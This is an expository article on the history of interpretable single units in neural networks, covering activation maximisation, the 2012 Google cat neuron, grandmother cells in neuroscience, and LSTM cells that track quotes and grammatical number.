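# Interpretable single neurons and early signs of polysemanticity

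## What a unit is and how researchers find out what it responds to

An interpretable unit, or interpretable neuron, is a single component of an artificial neural network whose responses a person can describe correctly in a short phrase, such as "cat faces" or "text inside quotation marks". Between 2012 and 2020, researchers reported many such units in networks that sort images and networks that process text. They also found units that respond strongly to two or more unrelated kinds of input, now called polysemantic units, and began deleting units to see whether a network could work without them. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. If every unit stood for one thing, a person could read a network part by part, and much of the research on single units tries to find out how far units do stand for one thing.

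### Units, feature maps and directions

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another. To compute each number in the new list, the layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the total, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. Each position in the new list is a unit, and the number in that position for a given input is the unit's activation. A layer of 512 units therefore turns every photograph into 512 activations. Many papers call units "neurons".

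Most of the image networks in this history are convolutional. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights, called the filter, slides across the image, and the layer computes the same weighted sum at every position. The result is a grid of numbers, called a feature map or channel, which records where in the image the filter's pattern appears. Strictly, each number in the grid is a separate neuron, and *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) uses the word only in that sense. Researchers usually count the whole map as one unit, since all its numbers come from the same weights, and sum or average the numbers when they need a single activation. Counting whole maps also keeps the work manageable. Networks often contain millions of single-position neurons, according to *Learned Features*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, while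 the image classifier Inception V1 has a little over 5,000 channels across nine convolutional layers.

Researchers also read units in combination. Take a layer with only two units, and three photographs:

| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | 0.5 × unit 1 + 0.5 × unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Car | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Tree | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Unit 1 has the same activation for the dog and the car, so its activation alone can't distinguish them. Unit 2 has the same activation for the dog and the tree. The weighted sum in the last column separates the dog from both. A fixed set of weights like (0.5, 0.5) is called a direction because, if we plot the two activations as coordinates, the weights define an arrow. The dog photograph lies furthest along it. Unit 1 by itself is the direction (1, 0). The next layer computes its own weighted sums and can use (0.5, 0.5) as easily as (1, 0), so a researcher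 who inspects units one at a time is assuming that the network's features, the properties of the input that it represents, correspond to single units.

### Selective, describable, needed

Saying that a unit "detects zebras" can mean different things. It may mean that the unit is selective, responding more strongly to zebras than to other categories. It may mean that the unit is interpretable, meaning that a person can describe in a short phrase what makes it respond, and the description remains accurate on new inputs. Or it may mean that the unit is important, so that the network performs worse when researchers remove the unit's influence, usually by fixing its activation at zero (ablation).

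Suppose a network sorts photographs of ten animals, and one of its units has an average activation of 9 on zebras and 1 on the other nine animals. The unit is selective, but its activation is about 18 on half the zebra photographs and about 0 on the other half, and nobody who looks through them can find what separates the two halves. "Zebra" is the wrong description for half of the zebras, and no better short description is available. Fixing the unit at zero makes no difference, and the network still gets 95% of zebras right, because a dozen other units also respond to stripes. If the rest of the network had fewer stripe units, accuracy on zebras might have dropped to 70%, and the same unit, with the same activations, would have been important. A unit's importance depends on what the other units do, so it can't be determined from that unit's responses alone.

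*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), which sets out a framework for testing verbal descriptions of units, rejects the assumption that each unit has one correct description. Some units are polysemantic, and others respond to particular graphical patterns that no words describe well.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that pictures of what activates a unit encourage people to assume that the picture represents the unit's general behaviour, that the unit handles a clearly bounded part of the task, and that it is typical of its network. In their view, finding selective units is weak evidence for anything, and they ask for predictions that could fail. For example, if curve-selective units matter, ablating them should lower accuracy on round objects, and ablating the more selective ones should lower it more. If the network relies on combinations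 of units instead, removing a curve-selective direction should lower accuracy more than removing single units.

### Collecting the inputs that activate a unit most

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run the trained network over a large collection of images or sentences, record the unit's activation on each one, and look at those with the highest activations. If the top twenty images all show dog snouts, the researcher labels the unit "dog snout". Recent work on language models follows the same procedure but automates the labeling. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a method in which software selects the text samples with the highest activations, marks each word or word fragment with the unit's activation on a scale such as 0 to 10, and generates a description from the marked samples. Earlier work suggests that using more than five to ten samples adds little.

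The method is limited because it shows only a unit's strongest responses, on one collection of inputs, and doesn't show which part of each input mattered. In an example from Molnar's chapter, the top images all contain a dog and a tennis ball, so the unit may respond to the dog, to the ball, or to both together. The top inputs are also a small sample, since twenty images out of a million are 0.002% of what the researcher could have looked at. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticises earlier studies that asked people to rate a description against the top inputs alone, because such a rating doesn't test whether the description fits the unit's weaker activations, or whether everything that matches the description activates the unit. The paper proposes measuring the correlation between description and activation over all inputs.

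The pattern a unit seems to respond to can depend heavily on which collection of text researchers use. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined units in BERT, a language model from Google. In one dataset, the top sentences for unit 221 suggested a pattern related to the meanings of song titles. When the same model was given 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset built on Wikipedia, the unit's top sentences had nothing to do with song titles. Many units showed a clear pattern within each dataset that did not carry over to the others, so a reader who saw only one list of top sentences would have had no reason to doubt the pattern.

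Researchers can fix some of this by looking at more examples, using several datasets and sampling from the middle and bottom of the list as well as the top. Neuroscientists now do something similar with real neurons. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) ran 1.2 million photographs through a computer model of monkey visual neurons and kept the images predicted to excite each neuron most and those predicted to suppress it most.

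### Activation maximisation

The other basic method constructs an input instead of searching for one. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, pointed out that there is no need to restrict the search to images somebody happened to collect. With the network's weights held fixed, the activation h of a unit is a function of the input x alone, and one can look for the input that makes it largest:

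x\* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

The condition on the right fixes the overall size (the norm) of the input. Without it, the problem would often have no solution, because multiplying all the pixel values by ten can multiply the activation by ten.

The search works by gradient ascent. The computer starts from random pixels, calculates how much a small increase in each pixel would raise the activation (the list of these slopes is the gradient), and moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises it. It then rescales the image to the fixed size and repeats until the activation barely rises. For example, a unit with two inputs and weights 3 and 4 has an activation of 3 on the input (1, 0), which has size 1. The gradient is (3, 4). Adding a tenth of it gives (1.3, 0.4), which becomes about (0.96, 0.29) after rescaling to size 1 and raises the activation to about 4.04. Further steps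 approach (0.6, 0.8), where the activation reaches its maximum of 5. This input has the same proportions as the weights, which is always true for a unit in the first layer, so the method adds nothing there. It is useful in deeper layers, where nobody can read the answer off the weights.

Erhan and colleagues tried this method on two kinds of network that learn from unlabelled images, using handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and patches of natural photographs of 12 × 12. They ran the search from nine random starting images. To their surprise, most of the starts led to roughly the same pattern, although a third-layer unit's response is not mathematically guaranteed to have a single peak. Some of the patterns looked like pseudo-digits, others like corners. When they fed each pattern back into the network, it mostly excited the unit it came from and not the others. But on patches of 20 × 20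 pixels the search no longer converged on a single pattern, and they suspected that they had got their first results because the images were simple.

Unlike a top-activating photograph, an optimised image can separate what drives the unit from what merely tends to appear alongside it. But the network would never meet such an image in use, so the image need not resemble anything the unit responds to in practice. In large image classifiers, optimising without constraints yields mostly fine-grained noise. Olah and colleagues suppress the noise by shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly before each step, or by penalising fine detail. Stronger constraints give more natural pictures, but it may then be unclear how much of the picture comes from the network rather than the constraint. Even a clean result can mislead. Leavitt and Morcos retell an example in which a unit responds to random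 static, yet the "optimal" input is a plain grey square.

The most damaging evidence came later, in *Don't trust your eyes*. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose optimised images show arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the network treats ordinary photographs. They also found that standard networks process optimised images very differently from natural ones, which is harder to dismiss because those networks had not been deliberately manipulated.

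Optimised images and photographs that activate a unit work best as checks on each other. For one unit in Inception V1, Olah and colleagues produced an optimised image with eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to the top of a dog's head. When they optimised several images to differ from one another, some had no eyes. The photographs that activated the unit pointed to fur texture, and one showed a spoon with roughly the right colour and grain.

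### Grandmother cells and the Jennifer Aniston neuron

Neuroscientists argued about what single brain cells respond to long before anyone inspected an artificial network this way. A "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one complex, meaningful thing, such as a grandmother. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the term to a tall tale that Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In the tale, a neurosurgeon finds and ablates all of the about 18,000 neurons in a patient's brain that respond only to a mother. The patient then remembers a red dress that walked around the house, but not who wore it. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same kind of cell in 1967. The opposite view is ensemble coding, in which one cell responds to wrinkles, another to white hair, and another to several old women, and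 only the pattern across the whole group identifies a particular grandmother.

The most famous evidence comes from Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. They recorded 993 units in eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. A unit here is either one neuron or a few neighbouring neurons whose signals the recording could not separate. A total of 132 units responded to at least one picture, and each of these responded on average to only 2.8% of the pictures shown. One neuron, in the hippocampus, fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and for none of the other 80 pictures, which included her together with Brad Pitt. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her written name. In all, 51 units responded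 consistently to different views of the same person, building, animal or object.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues concluded that these cells form a sparse and explicit code, meaning that few cells respond to any one picture and that a very small number of them could in principle reveal who is in it. They did not conclude that the brain keeps one neuron per person, for three reasons. Some units responded to more than one individual, and half an hour of recording covers only a tiny part of what a patient could see. Also, if each cell responded to only one of all the things a person knows, a set of about ninety pictures would be unlikely to include it, so finding pictures that triggered responses suggests that each cell responds to several things. The study did not silence any of the cells, so it does not show how important they are.

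A follow-up paper, *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006), used data from 1,425 units to estimate that a typical cell responds to about half a percent of the things a person can recognise. For an adult who recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, that is 50 to 150 objects per cell, with around five million cells active for each object. The Aniston neuron also fired for Lisa Kudrow, Jennifer Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

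Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, still argued that the brain uses grandmother cells widely. The group behind the Aniston study prefers the term "concept cells", but a 2025 study by Cao and colleagues challenged that too. It proposed that some of these neurons respond to visual features shared by faces, not to the person's identity. The group replied in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) that the study showed each picture only once and counted weak responses, so that many of them could be false positives.

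## The face and cat neurons in Google's 2012 network

The recordings from patients' brains show cells that respond to very few people or objects, but not how those cells become so selective. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, asked whether an artificial network could develop a similarly selective unit from images that nobody had labeled as containing faces or not. If it could, they reasoned, a baby might in principle learn to group faces together just from seeing so many of them. The paper, from a team at Google and Stanford University, became famous for a unit that responded to cats.

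Until then, networks trained on unlabelled images had mostly learned to detect edges and blobs. Le and colleagues suspected that this was partly because researchers used small networks and tiny images, typically 32 × 32 pixels, to keep training times practical. The team made the dataset, the images, the network and the computer cluster much larger all at once.

### Training on YouTube frames

The training data consisted of 10 million colour images of 200 × 200 pixels, each a frame from a different YouTube video. To see how common faces were, the team ran a standard face detector on 100,000 small patches of these images and found faces in fewer than 3% of the patches.

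The network was an autoencoder, which turns its input into an internal code and is trained to rebuild the input from that code. It needs no labels, because the correct output for each image is the image itself. The network had nine layers, arranged as a three-layer stage repeated three times. The first layer in a stage computes weighted sums over a small region (18 × 18 pixels in the team's experiments). The second pools neighbouring filters by taking the square root of the sum of their squared activations. The third adjusts each activation for the level of activity around it.

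Pooling makes a unit less sensitive to the exact position of a pattern. In *Tera-scale deep learning*, a talk on the same work, Le (2012) gives an example with two filters that detect the same edge at two locations. If the edge is at the first location, the filters output 1 and 0, and the pooled value is √(1² + 0²) = 1. If it is at the second, they output 0 and 1, and the pooled value is again 1.

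The network had separate weights for each position in the image, whereas a convolutional network reuses the same filters across the image. A "neuron" in this paper is therefore one unit at one position, not a whole feature map. The network had about a billion weights in total, when other large networks of the time had around 10 million.

Training adjusted the encoding weights W₁ and the decoding weights W₂ in each stage to make the following sum as small as possible:

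Σᵢ ( ‖W₂W₁ᵀx⁽ⁱ⁾ − x⁽ⁱ⁾‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx⁽ⁱ⁾)²) )

Here x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th image or, in the later stages, the output of the stage below. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty on the pooled features. Hⱼ specifies which filters belong to pool j and stays fixed during training, ε is a small constant, and λ, which the team set to 0.1, is the weight on the penalty.

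The square root gives a lower penalty when activity is concentrated in a few pools than when it is spread across many. Suppose four filters each have an activation of 1, and ignore ε. The penalty is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 if they belong to four different pools, but √4 = 2 if they share one. Training therefore tends to put filters that are active on the same images into the same pool, and to leave most pools inactive on any given image, without any term in the formula specific to faces or cats.

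A single copy of the network ran on 169 machines. The team trained five copies at once on different parts of the data, and the copies exchanged weight updates through central servers. According to the paper, training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores, but Le said in his talk that it took a week on 2,000 machines.

### How the team found the neurons

The network was trained without labels, so its training did not identify what each unit responded to. To find out whether any units responded to faces, the team assembled a labelled test set of 37,000 images. It contained 13,026 faces from a public collection, and the rest were random pictures from ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs.

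They then tested every neuron as a face detector. For each one, they found its lowest and highest activation on the test set and placed 20 equally spaced thresholds in between. If a neuron's activations ran from 0 to 21, the thresholds would be the whole numbers from 1 to 20. At each threshold, they classified an image as a face if the neuron's activation was above it, and calculated the share of images classified correctly. A neuron's score was its accuracy at the best threshold, and the reported result was the score of the best neuron in the network.

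The best neuron detected faces with 81.7% accuracy. Always guessing "no face" would get 64.8%, the share of test images without a face. Cats and human bodies are also common on YouTube, so the team repeated the procedure with a test set for each, keeping the same proportion of positive images. The best neurons reached 76.7% for bodies and 74.8% for cat faces.

| Accuracy (%) | Faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
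|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Best neuron, same network with random weights | 67.0 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Best neuron in the first layer | 71.0 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| Best linear filter | 74.0 | 68.1 | 67.2 or 67.8 |
| Best neuron, trained without contrast adjustment | 78.5 | 71.8 | 69.3 |
| Best neuron, full trained network | 81.7 | 76.7 | 74.8 |

Some of these numbers vary slightly within the paper. The figure for cats is 74.8% in the text but 74.6% in one table, and the figures for bodies and for the cat filter also differ by a few tenths of a point. These differences don't affect the comparison.

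The "best linear filter" is a tough baseline, chosen from 100,000 random patches of the training images. The team measured how closely each patch matched every test image and gave each patch the same choice of 20 thresholds. A patch that happened to show a face could serve as a crude face template. The best patch scored 74.0% on faces, well above the untrained network, so a good part of the task doesn't require a deep network. The patches did much worse on cats, where the trained neuron beat the best of them by about seven points.

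The team also used the two methods described earlier, finding the test images with the highest activations and activation maximisation, to check what the best neurons responded to. The optimised image looked like a blurred face for the face neuron and like a cat's face for the cat neuron.

The team also tested whether the face neuron tolerated changes to a face. They shifted and rescaled ten face images, used ten series of photographs of heads turning away from the camera, and plotted the neuron's average response. The plots in Le's talk cover shifts of up to 20 pixels, scales from 0.4 to 1.6 times the original, and turns of up to 90 degrees. Le and colleagues concluded that the neuron was robust to all of these changes. Its tolerance to turning is the most interesting result because nothing in the network's design directly provides for it. But ten faces is a small sample, and the average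 response doesn't show how many turned faces the neuron would still classify correctly.

In the most informative control, the team ran a face detector over the training images, removed every image in which it found a face, and retrained the network. The best neuron's accuracy on faces fell from 81.7% to 72.5%, slightly below the best linear filter. This is good evidence that the face neuron depended on seeing faces in training, and did not come from the architecture or general experience with photographs alone. The evidence would be stronger if the paper also reported a run that removed the same number of images without faces.

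### What an accuracy of 74.8% amounts to

The cat test set contained 10,000 cat faces and 18,409 other images. A rule that always answers "no" would get all 10,000 cat faces wrong. The cat neuron, at 74.8% accuracy, makes about 7,160 errors, a little over a quarter fewer than the rule. The face neuron does better, making about 6,770 errors compared with 13,026 for the same rule, or roughly half as many.

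The accuracy also doesn't show how many of the neuron's 7,160 errors were missed cats and how many were false alarms. If all were missed cats, the neuron would detect only 28% of the cats but have no false alarms. If all were false alarms, it would detect every cat but also respond to 39% of the other images. The errors were probably a mix, and the paper gives histograms of the activations but no separate rates for the two kinds of error.

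Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, recommend reporting both the hit rate (the share of cats above the threshold) and the false-alarm rate (the share of other images above it). One of their measures, informedness, is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Always answering "no" scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1. The cat neuron's published accuracy implies an informedness between 0.28 and 0.61. When Gale and colleagues applied such measures to a later image classifier, even its most selective hidden units had low hit rates, high false-alarm rates, or both, and they concluded that these units were poor object detectors. "Cat detector" also seems too strong a name for the 2012 neuron, which tends to respond more to cat faces than to other images.

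### Picking the best of many

Le and colleagues used the same images to choose the neuron, set its threshold and calculate its accuracy. This generally makes a result look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 people each guess the outcomes of 20 coin tosses. The best of them will probably get 17 or more right, but has no better chance than anyone else on the next 20 tosses. The usual remedy is to pick the neuron and threshold on one set of images and measure accuracy on another. The network had not trained on the test images, but that does not remove the bias from using them to pick the neuron.

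Pure luck can't have contributed much to the cat neuron's gain of ten percentage points in accuracy, because the test sets were large. With 28,409 images, chance typically moves a measured accuracy by about 0.3 points, so even the best of a million neurons unrelated to cats would be very unlikely to gain two points.

A more serious possibility is that any large network has some units that respond slightly more to cat faces for a trivial reason, such as responding more to round shapes in the middle of the picture. The network with random weights tests this, because its best neuron was selected the same way. That neuron reached only 66.0% on cats, so training accounts for most of the gain.

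Other researchers have since argued about how selective untrained networks can be. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, found an average of about 250 face-selective units among the 43,264 units in one layer of a network with random weights. They selected units using a statistical test with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand and did not correct for the number of units tested, so about 43 would be expected by chance. The rest are harder to attribute to chance, because as a group the selected units also responded more strongly to faces that were not used to select them.

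Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, came to a different conclusion with a stricter test. They counted a unit as face-selective only if it responded much more to faces than to every other category in one set of images, then checked the selected units on a second, independent set. All 36 trained networks had units that passed for faces, bodies and scenes, while none of 20 untrained networks met the criterion across the three categories. With a looser threshold, some units in untrained networks passed, but their preferences did not hold up consistently on the second set. Both studies fit the small advantage over guessing that Le and colleagues measured in their own untrained network, since a random network may contain weak preferences for faces even though the strong ones come from training.

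Le and colleagues took their cat faces from one collection and their other images from ImageNet, so any consistent difference between the two, such as how tightly the photographer framed the subject, could have raised the neuron's score. The face test has the same problem. The comparison with a random network doesn't solve it, but a second set of images would also have helped here. The body test is less exposed to this problem because its positive and negative images came from the same benchmark of street scenes, and its best neuron still reached 76.7%.

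*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) replicated the basic finding with a similar network of 1.8 billion weights, trained on a newly collected set of 10 million YouTube thumbnails. Using graphics processors cut the number of machines from 1,000 to three. The best neurons scored 88.2% on faces, 80.2% on upper bodies and 73.0% on cats, on test sets weighted to be comparable with the original. In a random network the best neuron scored 64.8%, almost exactly what guessing would achieve. The replication was only partly independent, since Andrew Ng was an author of both papers and Le helped with the second, but the network was trained from scratch on different frames.

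Coates and colleagues then trained a network with nearly the same architecture but 11 billion weights. To their surprise, its best neurons were less selective, scoring 86.5% for faces, 74.5% for upper bodies and 69.4% for cats. Making an unsupervised network larger therefore does not always produce more selective neurons. The team suggested that networks of this size might need new algorithms or new methods of analysis.

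None of these experiments tested whether the network used its cat neuron. The obvious test would be to ablate the neuron and see whether this hurts the network's ability to rebuild pictures of cats more than ablating another neuron does, but Le and colleagues did not report one. They did build an image classifier on top of the network, but it used the whole top layer, and the additional training changed the weights underneath. The evidence supports calling the neuron selective and, more loosely, interpretable, but it does not show that the neuron was important.

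### The cat neuron in the press

*How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000* (Markoff, 2012), an article in the New York Times, brought the story to the public. Markoff wrote that Google's network, shown 10 million images from YouTube, looked for cats, as millions of people do on the site. Jeff Dean, one of the project's leaders, told him, "It basically invented the concept of a cat." The Taipei Times (2012) reprinted the article four days later. *Google team* (Owano, 2012), a report for the science news site Phys.org, also said that computers could teach themselves to recognise cats.

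In the paper, the researchers chose to look for a cat neuron because cats are common on YouTube. They collected 10,000 labelled cat faces and searched the network for the neuron that best separated them from other pictures. Dean and Ng (2012) stressed in Google's announcement, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, that nobody had told the network what a cat was or given it a single image labelled as one. This is true of the training, but the researchers needed labels to pick out the neuron and measure its accuracy.

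Neither Markoff nor Owano gave that accuracy. Markoff wrote instead that the network had roughly doubled the accuracy of earlier systems at recognising 20,000 kinds of object. The paper reports a 70% increase, from 9.3% to 15.8%, on about 22,000 categories. The 15.8% came from the classifier, which the team had trained further on millions of labelled ImageNet pictures. The same classifier without any unsupervised training reached 13.6%, so learning from unlabelled images contributed 2.2 of the 6.5 points. On an older version of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories, the classifier scored 16.1% without unsupervised training, below the earlier best of 16.7%, and 19.2% with it.

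Markoff also reported that the network seemed to mirror biologists' theories of neurons that detect significant objects. In the same article, Ng called the comparison between the network's parameters and synapses "loose and frankly awful". Later evidence supports his caution. Dipani and Ratan Murty compared face-selective units in modern networks with the region of the human brain that responds most to faces. Across 515 photographs, the region's responses in one person predicted those in another with a median correlation of 0.98 after correcting for noise. The best network's correlation was about 0.3 lower. Both the units and the brain region responded more strongly to faces than to other things, but the order of their responses to individual pictures differed.

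The ghostly cat face that illustrated the coverage probably did more than any number to make the neuron famous. The researchers had computed it by activation maximisation, so it is not a picture that the network had stored. *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016), a long New York Times magazine article on Google's AI team, mentions another pattern from the same network that looked like a cross between an ottoman and a goat. The team's scoring procedure would never have found the unit behind that pattern, because it needed labelled images and nobody has a labelled set of such hybrids.

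### What replaced the method

Supervised training soon overtook the paper's unsupervised approach. Later in 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students won a major ImageNet contest with AlexNet, a convolutional network trained from the start on more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Gale and colleagues note that many people credit its success with starting the modern era of neural network research. For the next several years, most work on single units in image networks used supervised networks, which had already been trained with labels for the categories that researchers looked for.

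Learning from unlabelled images returned later as self-supervised training. A network might learn to fill in hidden parts of a picture, or to recognise that two altered copies come from the same photograph, rather than to rebuild each image under a sparsity penalty as the 2012 network did. Category-selective units also appear in networks trained by other methods. Dipani and Ratan Murty studied 36 trained networks that differ in architecture, training data and training objective, and all of them contain units that respond more to faces than to anything else in the test.

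## Memory cells that track line length, quotes and brackets

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) studied networks that read text one character at a time. They found units that seemed to track properties such as whether a character lies inside quotation marks or how many characters have passed since the last line break. A short program can label these properties, whereas Le and colleagues needed thousands of labelled photographs to find out whether a unit responded to cats. A unit that tracks such a property has to stay active long after the character that first activated it, so it needs some form of memory.

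### How an LSTM cell stores a value

The networks were language models, which learn to predict what comes next in a text, in this case the next character. They were also recurrent, meaning that at each character the network computes its activations from that character and from its own activations one step earlier. Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long texts because the training signal tends to vanish or explode as it passes back through many steps. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997 to address this. Each unit in an LSTM is a cell with a stored value c, which the network updates at every step t:

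c_t = f · c_(t−1) + i · g

The cell's output is h_t = o · tanh(c_t), where tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. The forget gate f, the input gate i and the output gate o are numbers between 0 and 1, and the candidate g is between −1 and 1. At every character, the network uses learned weights to compute all four from the current input and the layer's previous outputs. The forget gate sets how much of the old value the cell keeps, the input gate sets how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate sets how much of tanh(c_t) the rest of the network receives.

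Suppose an opening quotation mark sets f = 0, i = 1 and g = 1, which replaces the old value of c with 1. At every character inside the quotation, f = 0.999 and i = 0, so c shrinks by 0.1%. After 230 characters, c is 0.999²³⁰ ≈ 0.79. The closing mark then sets f = 0, i = 1 and g = −1, so c becomes −1. Plain text often uses the same character for both marks, but the gates also depend on the layer's previous outputs, so the second mark can have a different effect from the first.

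The forget gate has to be very close to 1 for this to work, as the share of the original value that survives shows:

| Forget gate | After 20 characters | After 100 | After 230 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12% | 0.003% | almost nothing |
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% | 10% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 79% |

### Cells in models of *War and Peace* and Linux

Karpathy and colleagues trained models on Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, which is about 3.3 million characters of almost plain English, and on 6.2 million characters of source code from the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, which is full of brackets, indentation and comments. Their LSTMs had one to three layers of 64 to 512 cells each. To show what a cell responded to, they printed passages and coloured each character according to the cell's value at that point.

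One cell's value was high at the start of each line and fell slowly until the next line break. Another turned on inside quotations. Others were active in the parentheses after an "if" in the code, or inside strings and comments, and one became more active the further a block of code was indented. *Recurrent Neural Networks*, a university lecture by Schiele and Fritz (2019), reprints Karpathy's slides about these cells under the title "Hunting interpretable cells". Most of the cells on the slides have names such as "quote detection cell", but the last is labelled "something interesting cell (not quite sure what)".

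The quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters. Training could not have taught it to do this directly, because the team adjusted the weights by tracing each prediction error back through at most 100 characters. They suggest that such cells first develop on shorter patterns and then generalise to longer ones. This is plausible because an LSTM applies the same weights at every character, however far into a quotation it is.

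Karpathy and colleagues also measured how often each gate was almost fully open (above 0.9) or almost shut (below 0.1), which doesn't depend on interpreting coloured text. Several cells had forget gates above 0.9 nearly all the time. The team described them as almost perfect integrators, which add up their inputs and erase very little. No cell had a forget gate that was consistently below 0.1, so none consistently erased nearly all of its stored value. In all the models, most first-layer gates stayed in the middle of the range, which the team struggled to explain. These statistics show that some cells could have long memories, but a threshold of 0.9 is too low to identify cells that hold a value for hundreds of characters, because a cell with its forget gate at exactly 0.9 loses half its value in about seven characters.

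The networks' predictions are better evidence that they kept track of distant characters. The team compared the LSTM with a model that predicts each character from only the previous 20. The LSTM was clearly better at predicting the ends of lines in *War and Peace*, which come about every 70 characters. It was also better at predicting closing braces in the Linux code, which can come hundreds of characters after the opening brace. Its advantage grew with the distance between the braces up to about 60 characters and then levelled off, and the team suspected that the LSTM had trouble keeping track of braces for longer than that. So the network as a whole may have had a shorter memory for braces than one of its cells had for quotations. Braces are harder because they can be nested, and a cell that is only on or off can't record how many are open.

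### What the coloured text leaves open

These predictions don't show which cells the network relied on, and the paper's only evidence for that is the coloured passages. The team didn't report the quotation cell's hit rate or false-alarm rate, so a reader can't tell how often the cell missed a quotation or turned on outside one. They could have measured both rates by using a program to mark every character in the test text as inside or outside a quotation. Gale and colleagues later recommended similar measures for image networks. The team also didn't ablate the cell to see whether the network would then fail to close its quotations.

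The paper doesn't include a count of interpretable cells either. In a blog post the same year, Karpathy estimated that about 5% of cells had learned something interesting and interpretable, but he did not explain how he decided which cells qualified. In the largest LSTM in the paper, which had three layers of 512 cells, 5% would be about 77 cells. He also warned that his interpretations of individual cells were loose, because the information in a recurrent network is largely distributed over many cells. A reader who saw only the illustrated examples could easily have concluded that most of the network was this interpretable.

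### Two cells that carry grammatical number

Four years later, *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) supplied the missing kind of test, but for grammar rather than quotation marks. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to agree with "boy", and a model that uses only the nearest noun will produce "greet". To get the verb right, the network must store whether the subject is singular or plural and keep that information unchanged through the noun in between.

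The team used an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, which other researchers had trained to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. They generated sentences from templates, 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns. They counted an answer as correct if the network gave the right form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would get about 50%. They then fixed each of the 1,300 units at zero, one at a time, and repeated the test.

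Units 776 and 988, both in the second layer, stood out. The table shows their effect on sentences with one noun between subject and verb. A dash means accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points.

| Example | Full network (%) | Without unit 776 (%) | Without unit 988 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
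| The boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |

Unit 776 matters only when the subject is plural, and unit 988 only when it is singular. No other unit's removal consistently reduced accuracy to around chance on the hard sentences, in which the two nouns differ in number. Lakretz and colleagues called the pair "grandmother cells", a term they also used for a unit that other researchers had found to track the sentiment of reviews. They reported that the key findings held when they retrained the network with different random starting weights and different settings.

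The gates of these units work much like those in the quotation example. When a singular subject arrives, unit 988's forget gate clears the old value and its input gate admits a new one. The input gate then mostly closes, and the forget gate stays near 1 until the verb. For a plural subject, the input gate stays mostly closed and the cell stores little, which would explain why fixing the cell at zero does little harm to performance on plural sentences.

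The number units' gates need a signal for when the verb is due. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units whose activity predicts how deeply a word is embedded in the grammatical structure of its sentence. They found one, unit 1150, whose activity rises from the subject to the verb and then drops abruptly. Its weights to the two number units' forget gates are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and its weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below it. While unit 1150 is active, it therefore pushes the forget gates open and the input gates shut.

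The evidence for unit 1150 is weaker than the evidence for the number units. When the team ablated units one at a time, removing some of them reduced accuracy to around chance, but removing unit 1150 did not. Ablating all the syntax units together reduced accuracy on most of the hard tasks more than ablating random groups of the same size, but this doesn't isolate what unit 1150 contributes.

Ablating units one at a time also failed to reveal part of the network's mechanism for easy sentences. On sentences like "the boy greets the guy", the full network scored 100%, and no single ablation noticeably changed this. The team found ten other units in the second layer that encoded whether the most recent noun was singular or plural. Ablating all ten together reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than 1,000 ablations of ten random units did. These units are apparently redundant,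 so the network can lose one and still work. The network stored grammatical number in a small group of redundant units over short distances, and in one unit for singular and one for plural over long distances.

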